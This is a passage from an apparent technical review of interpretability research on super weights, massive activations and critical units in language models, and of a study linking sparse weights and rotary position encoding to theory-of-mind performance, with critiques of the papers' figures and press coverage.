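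Llama-7B has about 11,000 neurons in each layer. If the signs are random, 11,000 ordinary products of a weight and an input add up to roughly 0.2 in size. A large weight multiplied by an ordinary input has no noticeable effect on that sum, and a large input multiplied by an ordinary weight has only a slight one. The output reaches a hundred times its usual size only when the large weight multiplies the large input.

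Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models. Four have one each, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. When a model has several, they tend to feed the same channel. All three in Llama-30B feed channel 5,633, and all four in OLMo-7B feed channel 269. The single super weight in Llama-2-13B feeds channel 4,743, one of the two that stood out in the 2023 study, which used a different method. The list includes a super weight in layer 24 of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, although Yu and colleagues state that super weights always occur in an early layer.

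### How the damage spreads

Removing the super weight from Llama-7B had these effects:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tests | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 largest other weights zeroed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Super weight zeroed, its activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

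The second row is a strong control. Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, so size can't explain the effect in this model. The abstract somewhat overstates the loss by describing a rise in perplexity of three orders of magnitude and accuracy no better than guessing. In Llama-7B, perplexity rises 214-fold, and guessing would average about 29% on these tests. The drop is clearest on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage instead of choosing from a list.

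In layer 2, multiplying the gate and up numbers produces a large value at neuron 7,003. The super weight amplifies this value and adds the result to channel 3,968 of the residual stream, creating a massive activation that stays in place through the rest of the network. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations in 2024 and explained them as constants that the model uses like a fixed bias, since they have the same position and nearly the same size whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight, the activation shrank by 75%, so other weights must supply the remainder.

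Every later layer normalises the stream before reading it, and one huge value changes how it reads all the other channels. Take a token with 4,096 channels, one holding a spike of 640 and the others values of about 1. Normalisation divides every channel by the root mean square of them all, which gives:

| Spike before normalisation | Spike after | Other channels after |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 63.7 | 0.10 |
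| 634 (1% lower) | 63.7 | 0.10 |
| 160 (75% lower) | 59.4 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the spike intact, the later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the token was. Cutting the spike by 75% hardly changes its normalised value, but makes the rest of the token's normalised vector nearly four times as large. If the token serves as an attention sink, its key vector changes too, and attention that used to go to it may spread over other tokens. This step is plausible but less well tested than the others, because Yu and colleagues' account goes straight from the activation to the output probabilities.

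Removing the super weight from Llama-7B makes common function words and punctuation more probable in its output. Averaged over 500 LAMBADA prompts, the removal roughly doubled the probability of "the", multiplied that of the full stop by five and that of the comma by ten. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's first choice was "the", at 9.0%. The damaged model seems to have lost most of its ability to use context but kept some information about which words are common. Its perplexity of 1,211 is consistent with this, since it is very high but still far below the 32,000 of a uniform guess.

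The restoration experiment tests how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation. Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight, restored the activation in the layer where it first appears, and concluded that this recovered about 42% of the lost quality. That figure is unreliable because the restored scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the intact model's to the second decimal, while restoration recovers less than half of the loss on each of the others. A copying error seems likely. Across the other five tests, restoration recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy. It reverses only about a tenth of the damage when measured by loss on Wikipedia text.

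So the massive activation explains part of the damage, perhaps a small part. One reason may be that the repair restores a single value, while the super weight multiplies neuron 7,003's activation for every token. Even with the repair, removing the weight slightly changes channel 3,968 at all the other positions.

Increasing a super weight has much less effect than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 and found that some amplification raised accuracy, usually by a fraction of a point. A memory fault that flips one stored bit is harmless almost anywhere in a model, but it could ruin the model if it hits a super weight.

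The damage also seems repairable without restoring the original weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, zeroed one of the two published super weights in OLMo-1B, which broke the model, and then trained a small patch of nearby weights. It reports that the patch learned a new, more distributed circuit instead of rebuilding the old one. This is one informal experiment on one model, but it suggests that the model depends on the weight because of how training happened to arrange its weights, and that other arrangements can serve the same function.

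### Units that fail together

Qin and colleagues looked for whole units instead of single weights in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. First they add random noise to the token vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and rank every unit by how much its value changes on average. Then they mask the units cumulatively in that order, one at a time, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

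Every model reached that threshold, after between 3 and 45 units. Three units sufficed in six of the models. The results for six models show how much the outcomes differ:

| Model | Units masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.2 | 1.76 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1.58 million |
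| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1.48 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Larger models were not consistently harder to break. Masking three units was enough for the model with 72 billion weights, while the one with 32 billion took 45. The 21 models also did not all collapse equally badly. A perplexity of 101 is bad, but it is far below what uniform guessing would give. Masking up to 1,000 units in Qwen2.5-32B did not raise its perplexity a hundredfold. A handful of units can therefore destroy many of these models, but not at least this one.

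In three models with 70 billion weights or more, masking the critical units reduced the score on seven tests to zero. Several of these tests partly measure whether the model can answer in the right format. MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, accepts only answers with a fixed wording, and the programming test checks whether the response contains code, not whether the code works. A score of zero therefore means the model can no longer write usable text, as the perplexity already indicated.

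The critical units are mostly in the down matrices of the first and last few layers. A unit there probably means one of the matrix's outputs, the value one layer adds to one channel. If so, masking it removes a massive activation at its source, along with everything else the layer adds to that channel. In their slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Qin and colleagues also connect their finding with super weights. Units in the up and gate matrices matter much less. Masking the 1,000 highest-ranked of these raised perplexity from 18 to 43 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 13 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B.

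Critical units differ from super weights in one important way. In two small Llama models, the researchers masked every possible subset of the four critical units:

| Units masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

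Either model keeps working as long as any one of the four units remains, and collapses when all four are removed. The same happened in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B when the researchers asked it for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after they masked one unit, 46% after two, and 0.0005% after three, when it ranked below 30,000 other tokens.

Qin and colleagues attribute the threshold to a tightly coupled circuit whose remaining members can compensate for a missing one. Normalisation alone might also produce the threshold. Suppose that four channels of one token each hold a spike of 640, and the other channels hold values of about 1. Normalisation reduces those other values to 0.05. Removing three of the spikes raises them only to 0.10, because the remaining spike still dominates the root mean square. Removing the fourth raises them to 1. Recording the values of the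 four units for each token would show whether anything like this happens in the real models.

It is less clear how many of the units matter in the larger sets. The search adds units in ranked order and never tries leaving one out, so a set of 45 may include units that aren't needed. The subset test rules this out only for the two models with four-unit sets.

Critical weights and critical units both appear to form before fine-tuning. The super weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B are at the same coordinates in the instruction-tuned versions of those models. Masking the seven units that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also ruined two related base models, and raised the perplexity of Llama-3-70B from 4.35 to 33 million. The text used to search for units did not affect the result, provided it had more than ten tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16 inputs in several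 languages and styles all led to the same three units.

The researchers also report that the collapse is the same at 16, 32 and 64 bits of precision. They argue from this that the critical units aren't just units with unusually large values, but it shows only that rounding errors don't cause the collapse. The noise test may well pick out units with large values, because a unit whose value is usually 500 can change more than one whose value is usually 0.5.

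### What the replication refutes

In July 2026, Shreyas Subramanian and two colleagues at Amazon published *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed published super weights in five models, and in five others they zeroed two of the largest weights instead:

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Published coordinates* | | | |
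| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| *Largest weights* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
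| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The results in the upper half are a clean confirmation by a separate team. The replication credits the coordinates for Llama-3-8B to the paper by Yu and colleagues, but they are not in the table published there. Qin and colleagues wrote that removing super weights only lowers accuracy, while masking their units destroys language altogether. The replication contradicts the first claim, since removing one weight from Mistral-7B pushed its perplexity beyond what the program could represent.

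Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the lower half that the phenomenon does not extend to all language models. Their experiment can't show that, because the two halves differ in both the models and the method of choosing weights. It does refute the idea that one can find super weights by looking for large ones. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at about 1.20, does nothing, even though they exceed those in OLMo-1B, at about 0.83. As the multiplication table above shows, a large weight with an ordinary input contributes very little. Running the search for activation spikes on these five models would have tested the broader claim.

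Some of the five already show evidence of fragility. Qin and colleagues raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 12 to 401 by masking 11 units, and they destroyed the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B by masking four units in each. These models may still have no super weight. In the Llama models, masking any one of the critical units did almost no harm, so deleting a single weight that feeds one of them would probably do little either. Some models may depend heavily on one weight, while others depend on several units that can compensate for one another.

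The replication also checked whether the search finds the same weights for different prompts. In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and the next most common position did so in 63% of them. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model. A reliable spike therefore doesn't show that the model needs the weight, and the decisive test is still to set the weight to zero.

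### Would a Fisher ranking find these weights?

A weight's slope is proportional to its input, and a super weight has an enormous input. If that input is 200 times the usual size, and the output the weight feeds matters as much as any other, the squared slope is 40,000 times the usual size. The deletion cost also includes the square of the weight, so a super weight 50 times larger than its neighbours would gain another factor of 2,500. On this reasoning, both the squared slope and the deletion cost should rank it near the top.

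But a small change to the output may matter less than a small change to any other. In the normalisation example, lowering the spike of 640 by 1% raises the other channels by about 1%. Extending that trend in a straight line predicts that removing the spike would double them, but they actually grow tenfold. A Fisher score uses only the slope at the trained value, where the spike dominates and its exact size hardly matters, so the score contains little information about what happens when the spike disappears.

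Masking the four units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct one at a time raised the loss by 0.031, 0.021, 0.027 and 0.011, or 0.09 in total. Masking them together raised it by 11.4. If the loss were quadratic with no negative curvature, the square root of the joint rise could not exceed the sum of the square roots of the separate rises, so the joint rise could be at most 0.35. No such quadratic estimate that got the single removals right could therefore have predicted the collapse, even one using the full Fisher matrix, which includes interactions between units.

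A score that fails to predict the damage could still rank the right units highly. Qin and colleagues tested this on three models with 70 billion weights or more, ranking units by the magnitude of the gradient of perplexity with respect to their values. Masking up to 1,000 units in that order raised perplexity only modestly, and the rise soon levelled off. Ranking by the units' values did somewhat better but also failed to produce the collapse. Neither ranking multiplies the gradient by the value, as the loss proxy for neurons does, and experiments by Datta and colleagues suggest that this product finds damaging weights that neither factor finds alone. The results therefore count against ranking by gradients alone, and less clearly against ranking by the deletion cost.

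Subramanian and colleagues come closest to measuring curvature at individual weights. They reasoned that if a super weight's input is $M$ times the average, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight should be $M^2$ times as large as usual. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they took the top three candidates in each layer, estimated the curvature at each by changing the weight slightly in both directions, and compared it with the curvature at a random position in the same matrix. They expected a ratio of around 100. The mean was 2.5, the maximum 74.5 and the median 0.86, so at least half of the comparisons showed less curvature at the candidate than at the random weight.

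A second test measured how much the loss changed when each weight was moved by 0.0001. On average, the candidates were 3.4 times as sensitive as random weights, but the median ratio was 1.09. A typical candidate was therefore barely more sensitive than a random weight, and a few far more sensitive ones raised the mean. The paper summarises this as 3 to 72 times higher sensitivity, but those figures are the mean and the maximum.

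These numbers fit the idea that local slopes miss some critical weights, but they don't establish it. The researchers did not zero the candidates, so the few with high ratios may be the only critical ones. The effects of such small steps are also hard to measure. If the program stored the weights in a two-byte format, adding 0.0001 to a weight near 1 would give a sum that rounds back to the original value, and the measured loss would not change.

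A simple, direct test would be to compute Fisher scores for Llama-7B and look up the rank of the weight in row 3,968 and column 7,003 of layer 2's down matrix. In a related check, Yu and colleagues looked at SqueezeLLM, a compression method that keeps 0.05% of a model's weights at higher precision, and found that this set always included the super weights. But they describe the set as outliers and didn't test whether a Fisher score alone would have selected the super weights. The set is also large, and in Llama-7B it would contain more than three million weights.

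A rough ranking may be good enough for making a mask. If the mask selects 0.003% of the weights in a Llama-3-8B down matrix, a super weight only has to rank among the first 1,760 or so to be included. Subtracting a mask computed on general text would probably remove it, though, because a weight that every prompt relies on should score highly for both masks.

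## The theory-of-mind experiment

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe, including when they are mistaken. Wu and colleagues claim that in many language models this ability depends on an extremely small set of weights, in some cases fewer than one in 100,000. They found these weights by subtracting a mask for general text from a mask for theory-of-mind stories, then changed those weights and retested the models. The figures here come from the April 2025 preprint. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study that August.

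### False-belief stories

In one story, James leaves his car keys in a drawer and goes out for a run. While he is away, his wife Linda moves the keys to a key cabinet. The model then completes two sentences, one about where the keys will be taken from (the cabinet) and one about where James will look for them (the drawer). To complete the second correctly, it has to distinguish where James believes the keys are from where they actually are. Psychologists call this task unexpected transfer. In a related task, unexpected contents, someone reads a misleading label, such as "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, and doesn't look inside.

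Each false-belief story has three control versions in which the character's belief is true. Linda may leave the keys where they are, move them while James watches, or move them and then phone to tell him. The controls are needed because, as *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) explains, a model could pass the false-belief version without theory of mind by always answering as if the character were wrong.

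Michal Kosinski created the test, which has 20 items of each type. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the items by hand, so that models could not have memorised them, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Researchers disagree about whether success on such items amounts to theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent so that the character can see the popcorn, and models then got them wrong. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) want researchers to rule out learned associations before concluding that models have theory of mind. Wu and colleagues cite Ullman's objection but test only on Kosinski's items,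 so "theory of mind" in their results means accuracy on these stories.

### What the perturbation did

The researchers tested 15 open models. In every layer, they replaced the selected weights in each of the seven large matrices with the average of that matrix's other weights. For each model, the table shows the mask that lowered average accuracy most. The false-belief column averages two of the eight accuracy scores in the preprint, and the control column averages the other six. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

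| Model | Share selected | Average accuracy (%) | False belief (%) | Controls (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0030% | 61.7 → 49.0 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0002% | 60.8 → 51.7 | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0004% | 60.6 → 50.9 | 57.3 → 53.0 | 61.7 → 50.3 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.0016% | 64.9 → 47.9 | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
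| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0044% | 51.7 → 39.6 | 19.5 → 13.8 | 62.4 → 48.3 | 9.77 → 10.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.0050% | 56.6 → 40.2 | 17.3 → 12.3 | 69.8 → 49.5 | 13.18 → 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0002% | 50.6 → 42.9 | 45.0 → 36.5 | 52.5 → 45.1 | 7.82 → 7.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.0012% | 60.4 → 51.1 | 42.5 → 37.3 | 66.3 → 55.7 | 11.06 → 11.44 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0030% | 64.7 → 47.8 | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
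| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.0034% | 58.9 → 43.8 | 33.3 → 29.8 | 67.4 → 48.5 | 7.60 → 8.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0040% | 66.9 → 43.4 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0026% | 38.3 → 38.1 | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0008% | 55.0 → 48.8 | 26.8 → 17.8 | 64.4 → 59.1 | 13.15 → 14.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0026% | 50.4 → 42.6 | 21.3 → 18.3 | 60.1 → 50.8 | 25.06 → 28.30 |
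| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 0.0004% | 61.8 → 63.4 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Llama-3-8B fell from 61.69% to 49.00%, and Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 66.88% to 43.44%. These models all still wrote fluent text, whereas models that lose a super weight collapse.

The preprint calls the changes in perplexity marginal, which fits some models better than others. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points of accuracy while its perplexity rose by 3%, but in the seven models that lost more than 12 points, perplexity rose by 7% to 21%. For comparison, when Yu and colleagues zeroed the 7,000 largest ordinary weights in Llama-7B, its perplexity rose by about 7%. So the masks that most reduced accuracy on the stories also noticeably worsened general prediction, even though the researchers had already removed from the masks the weights that scored highest on general text.

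Only four of the models that declined had masks as small as the abstract's figure of 0.001%, and those four lost between 6 and 10 points. The larger drops came from masks of between 0.0016% and 0.005%.

Reporting only the most harmful of the 25 mask sizes exaggerates the drops somewhat, but not enough to explain them. Random masks over the same range of sizes had almost no effect, so picking the worst of them could not produce a drop of 23 points. Wu and colleagues also plotted the results for every size, which show that the drops don't depend on a single mask.

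Each score is based on a small number of answers, though. Most scores are multiples of 0.5, which fits 40 questions asked five times each, and the researchers report repeating every experiment five times. But all the scores for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are multiples of 2.5, as if each question had been asked only once. Qwen2.5-7B's average would still be based on 320 answers, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for its 23-point drop, but changes of a few points in a single category mean very little.

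### Rotary position encoding

The researchers explain the damage through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which 14 of the 15 models use. On its own, the comparison of a query with a key takes no account of where the two tokens are in the text. Rotary encoding adds this information by treating the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a token at position $p$, pair $m$ turns by

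$$p\,\theta_m, \qquad \theta_m = b^{-2m/d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and $b$ is a constant, originally 10,000. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give its value in Llama 3 as 500,000. Because queries and keys both rotate, only the distance between the tokens affects the comparison. If the query is at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, pair $m$ contributes

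$$\lVert q_m\rVert\,\lVert k_m\rVert\cos\big(\varphi_m + (j-i)\,\theta_m\big),$$

where $\varphi_m$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation.

The speed of rotation differs enormously between pairs. In Llama-3-8B, each attention head has queries of 128 numbers, or 64 pairs:

| Pair | Rotation per token | Rotation over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3° | about 16 full turns |
| 20 | 0.95° | 95° |
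| 40 | 0.016° | 1.6° |
| 63 | 0.0001° | 0.01° |

Moving a token by one place greatly changes what pair 0 contributes, so a head can use it to pick out a specific token, such as the previous one. Pair 40's contribution stays almost the same wherever the token is in a short story.

Barbero and colleagues examined how Google's Gemma 7B uses this range. In every layer, the queries and keys were much longer in the slow pairs than in the fast ones. A few heads relied on the fast pairs, and those heads attended to fixed positions. The researchers suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning. In support of this, they trained models of 2 billion weights without rotating some of the slowest pairs, and performance improved.

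In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found the same concentration of large values in all nine families of rotary models they checked. It was absent from four families without rotary encoding and from the value vectors, which rotary encoding does not change. Wu and colleagues call the pairs with the largest values the dominant frequencies.

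### The proposed mechanism

Each row of a query or key matrix produces one number in the query or key, so it belongs to one pair. The selected weights are concentrated in a few rows or columns. Judging by the preprint's averages for Llama-3-8B, those in a query matrix occupy fewer than 40 of its 4,096 rows or columns. In layer 2, they cluster around pairs 39 and 40, where the queries also have their largest values.

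In the paper's explanation, perturbing the weights disrupts the dominant frequencies, which changes the key of the first token. The angle between this key and the queries widens, so the first token attracts less attention and no longer works as an attention sink. The attention it had absorbed goes to other tokens, and the model loses track of the story.

The mask coincides with the dominant frequencies, as it probably would with any calibration text. The slope of a comparison with respect to a number in the query is the matching number in the key. Rows that feed pairs with large keys therefore tend to have steep slopes whatever the text, and Fisher scores square those slopes. A value identical in every key would cancel out, because the attention shares must add up to one, but the first token's key differs from the rest. The preprint's method also makes a match more likely, because it takes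 the three most frequently perturbed frequencies and counts only the one closest to the dominant frequency. Plotting the frequencies of the C4 mask next to those of the theory-of-mind mask would show whether the stories have any effect of their own.

The claim that the damage disrupts positional information is harder to defend. If the preprint numbers the pairs as in its formula, pairs 39 and 40 rotate by less than 2° over 100 tokens, so they carry almost no information about position within a short story. The perturbation there more likely destroys information about content. The researchers could accept this and keep most of their account, because finding the right place in a story also requires matching by content. For example, a query about the keys has to find the earlier tokens that mention them.

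The evidence on attention sinks consists of average lengths and angles:

| | Before rotation | After rotation | After perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the query | 12.95 | 12.95 | 12.76 |
| Length of the first token's key | 4.22 | 4.22 | 3.91 |
| Length of other keys | 22.48 | 22.48 | 22.19 |
| Angle between query and first key | 66.35° | 66.46° | 69.22° |
| Angle between query and other keys | 93.34° | 96.81° | 95.20° |

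The preprint's text says that rotary encoding narrows the angle to the first key, but its table shows the angle widening by 0.11°. The researchers compare this with the 2.77° caused by the perturbation and conclude that the perturbation "completely overwhelms the positional information". A simpler reading is that rotary encoding adds very little to this angle, at least on average.

Even a change of less than 3° could matter a great deal, because attention depends on the exponential of each comparison. If one query in a head of 128 numbers has these average values and there are 100 other tokens, the first token gets 59% of the attention before the perturbation and 32% after it. The same calculation suggests that the preprint emphasises the wrong angle. The first token's share would fall to 50% if only the comparison to the first key changed, and to 40% if only the comparisons to the other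 keys changed. The other keys are more than five times as long as the first, so a smaller change in angle has a larger effect. This is rough arithmetic on averages, and individual heads may behave quite differently.

Wu and colleagues also averaged the angles only over queries whose attention sink had shifted, so the change over all queries is probably smaller. They counted a sink as shifted if the attention changed by more than 0.01, which is a small change when the first token often receives more than half of the total. By this standard, over 30% of the sinks in layer 10 shifted. Their illustration, in which attention moves from small words like "the" to commas in the opening lines of *The Waste Land*, is from layer 0. That is an odd layer for showing a sink collapse, because the first token doesn't usually dominate in the bottom two layers.

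The preprint has no experiment that connects the sinks to the wrong answers. The researchers could restore the first token's original key in a perturbed model and check whether accuracy recovers, much as Yu and colleagues restored a massive activation after removing a super weight. Or they could change only that key in an intact model. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the shifted sinks cause the errors or are just another result of the same damage.

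### Beliefs or context

If the perturbation removed only the ability to represent a mistaken belief, a model would presumably answer with the facts and say that James looks in the cabinet. Accuracy would then fall on the false-belief stories but stay the same or improve on the controls, where the facts are the right answer to both questions.

Llama-3-8B comes closest to this pattern, with a drop of 31 points on false belief and 7 on the controls. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is similar. But in 9 of the 14 rotary models, scores fell more on the controls than on the false-belief stories. The average drop across all 14 was 8.7 points on false belief and 12.7 on the controls. Part of the reason is that some models started with low false-belief scores, such as Llama-3.2-1B, which got fewer than 20% of those questions right. Measuring each drop as a share of the starting score makes the comparison fairer,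 but the controls still fell more in seven models, while false belief fell more in six and one model tied.

The calibration stories may explain this, because they followed the same pattern as the test, including its controls. A weight could score highly just by helping the model keep track of a set of keys.

The researchers' other tests support the same conclusion. They asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens, a task they call contextual localization, and most of the perturbed models did much worse, especially on longer passages. The score is the share of the original tokens that appear anywhere in the output, so a model that turned "the dog bit the man" into "the man bit the dog" would still get a perfect score. The drop is therefore good evidence that the models left out words, but not direct evidence that they lost track of positions.

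Accuracy on MMLU also fell in most models. Business ethics suffered most, while high-school mathematics and global facts suffered little or improved. The researchers take this as a sign that the damage is concentrated in subjects related to theory of mind, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy also dropped markedly on logical fallacies, a subject that doesn't require attributing beliefs to anyone. Small models may also be close to guessing in mathematics, which would leave little accuracy to lose.

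Wu and colleagues include this wider damage in their first finding and base their proposed mechanism on it, since following who saw what depends on finding the right words in the story. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, also argue that theory of mind is not a self-contained ability in language models. They report evidence that it is integrated with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. If so, we shouldn't expect to find weights that serve only theory of mind, and "theory-of-mind-sensitive" mainly describes how Wu and colleagues found these weights, not what the weights do.

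Jin and colleagues, including Zirui Liu, who also worked on the theory-of-mind study, offer a more general interpretation. While the model read the prompt, they replaced the largest number in each head's query and key with an average, leaving the weights unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 4.0%, and accuracy on finding a short code hidden in filler text fell from 100% to between 0% and 9%. Accuracy on questions about which country a city is in, which the model can answer from memory, fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. Replacing the smallest numbers changed almost nothing. If the model needs large query and key values to make any use of the context, we would expect a mask that disrupts them to impair its performance on theory-of-mind stories.

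That study separates context from memory less clearly than its title suggests. Accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 95.4% to 11.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the output on that task became highly repetitive. Some of the accuracy was probably lost because the model failed to give any usable answer. Performance on the memory questions may have held up because their prompts are short and simple.

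### The model that got better at false beliefs

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average fell only from 38.25% to 38.13%. The preprint reports the most harmful mask for each model, so none of the 25 mask sizes lowered the average by more than that. This contradicts the preprint's statement that theory-of-mind performance declined substantially in all models. The model had the lowest starting score of the 15, so its score may have had less room to fall. The other 13 rotary models did fall by 6 to 23 points.

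A flat average also hides large changes. On unexpected contents, the model's accuracy moved as follows:

| Version of the story | Right answer about the belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | the label | 18.5% | 54.5% |
| Label is correct | the label | 47.0% | 56.0% |
| Character is told the contents | the contents | 77.0% | 40.0% |
| Character looks inside | the contents | 58.0% | 45.5% |

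All four changes are consistent with the damaged model becoming more inclined to repeat the label, whatever the character knew. It may not have become any better at understanding false beliefs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. Its score rose from 87.5% to 96.0% on the false-belief version but fell from 41.0% to 17.0% when the character looks inside.

Undamaged models can have the same bias. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives an example where ChatGPT solved a false-belief story but failed an easier version in which nobody is mistaken, probably because the false-belief story is well known. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues suspected that LLaMA2 scored high at spotting social blunders because it tended to assume that people don't know things.

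If a perturbation can raise false-belief accuracy by 36 points by changing which answer a model tends to give, a similar change in the opposite direction could lower accuracy in the other models. Comparing how often each model names the label and how often it names the contents, across all versions, would show whether the model lost an ability or only began to favor a different answer.

### Jamba and the role of rotary encoding

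Jamba-1.5-Mini, the only model in the study without rotary encoding, was also the only one whose average score clearly rose under masking. No mask size lowered the score, and larger masks tended to raise it more. The model's largest activations also show no preferred frequency. Wu and colleagues conclude that the sensitive pattern depends on rotary encoding, and that models without it must process theory of mind differently.

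Jamba differs from the other 14 models in much more than its position encoding. It combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with the earlier ones. Perturbing a few weights in its attention layers may have little effect simply because the model depends less on attention. A closer comparison would use GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which Jin and colleagues describe as sharing an architecture apart from rotary encoding. Only GPT-NeoX has the large query and key values. But both models are old and might not solve enough false-belief stories for a drop to show.

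The survey by Jin and colleagues supports one part of the argument, that rotary encoding goes together with concentrated large values. It provides no evidence on whether those values are specifically related to beliefs.

Jamba's results also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. Its copying gets much worse as passages grow longer, with or without the perturbation, yet it answered 67% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 57% for Llama-3-8B. A model can therefore copy poorly and still do well on these stories, at least in this architecture. If the same holds for rotary models, the loss of copying can't explain the loss of theory of mind, although both could still result from the same damage to attention.

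### From the preprint to the headlines

The preprint's title, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, describes the effect of sparse weights on theory of mind. The journal version's title, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, makes a stronger claim, because a weight can be necessary for an answer without encoding the ability behind it. The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*, is almost the same as the preprint's but omits a closing sentence about improving alignment and reducing bias. Wu went further in a later talk, *Sparsity and Scaling*, warning that compressing a model could destroy its "social circuits". The experiment gives only indirect grounds for this worry, because it replaced selected weights, whereas compression by rounding changes each weight slightly.

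Most press accounts leave out the damage to the models' other abilities. Stevens Institute of Technology, the university of two of the researchers, describes a "small, specialized set of internal connections" that handles social reasoning in its press release, *Mind Readers* (2025). Digital Watch's *Language models mimic human belief reasoning* calls the finding a step towards more human-like AI cognition. Petrova (2025) is more careful in the body of *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* than in its headline, reporting that the models also got worse at locating information in a text and that the researchers had not tested subtler skills such as detecting irony. But she also writes that the contrast with Jamba "confirmed" the link to rotary encoding, although a single model with a different architecture cannot confirm it.

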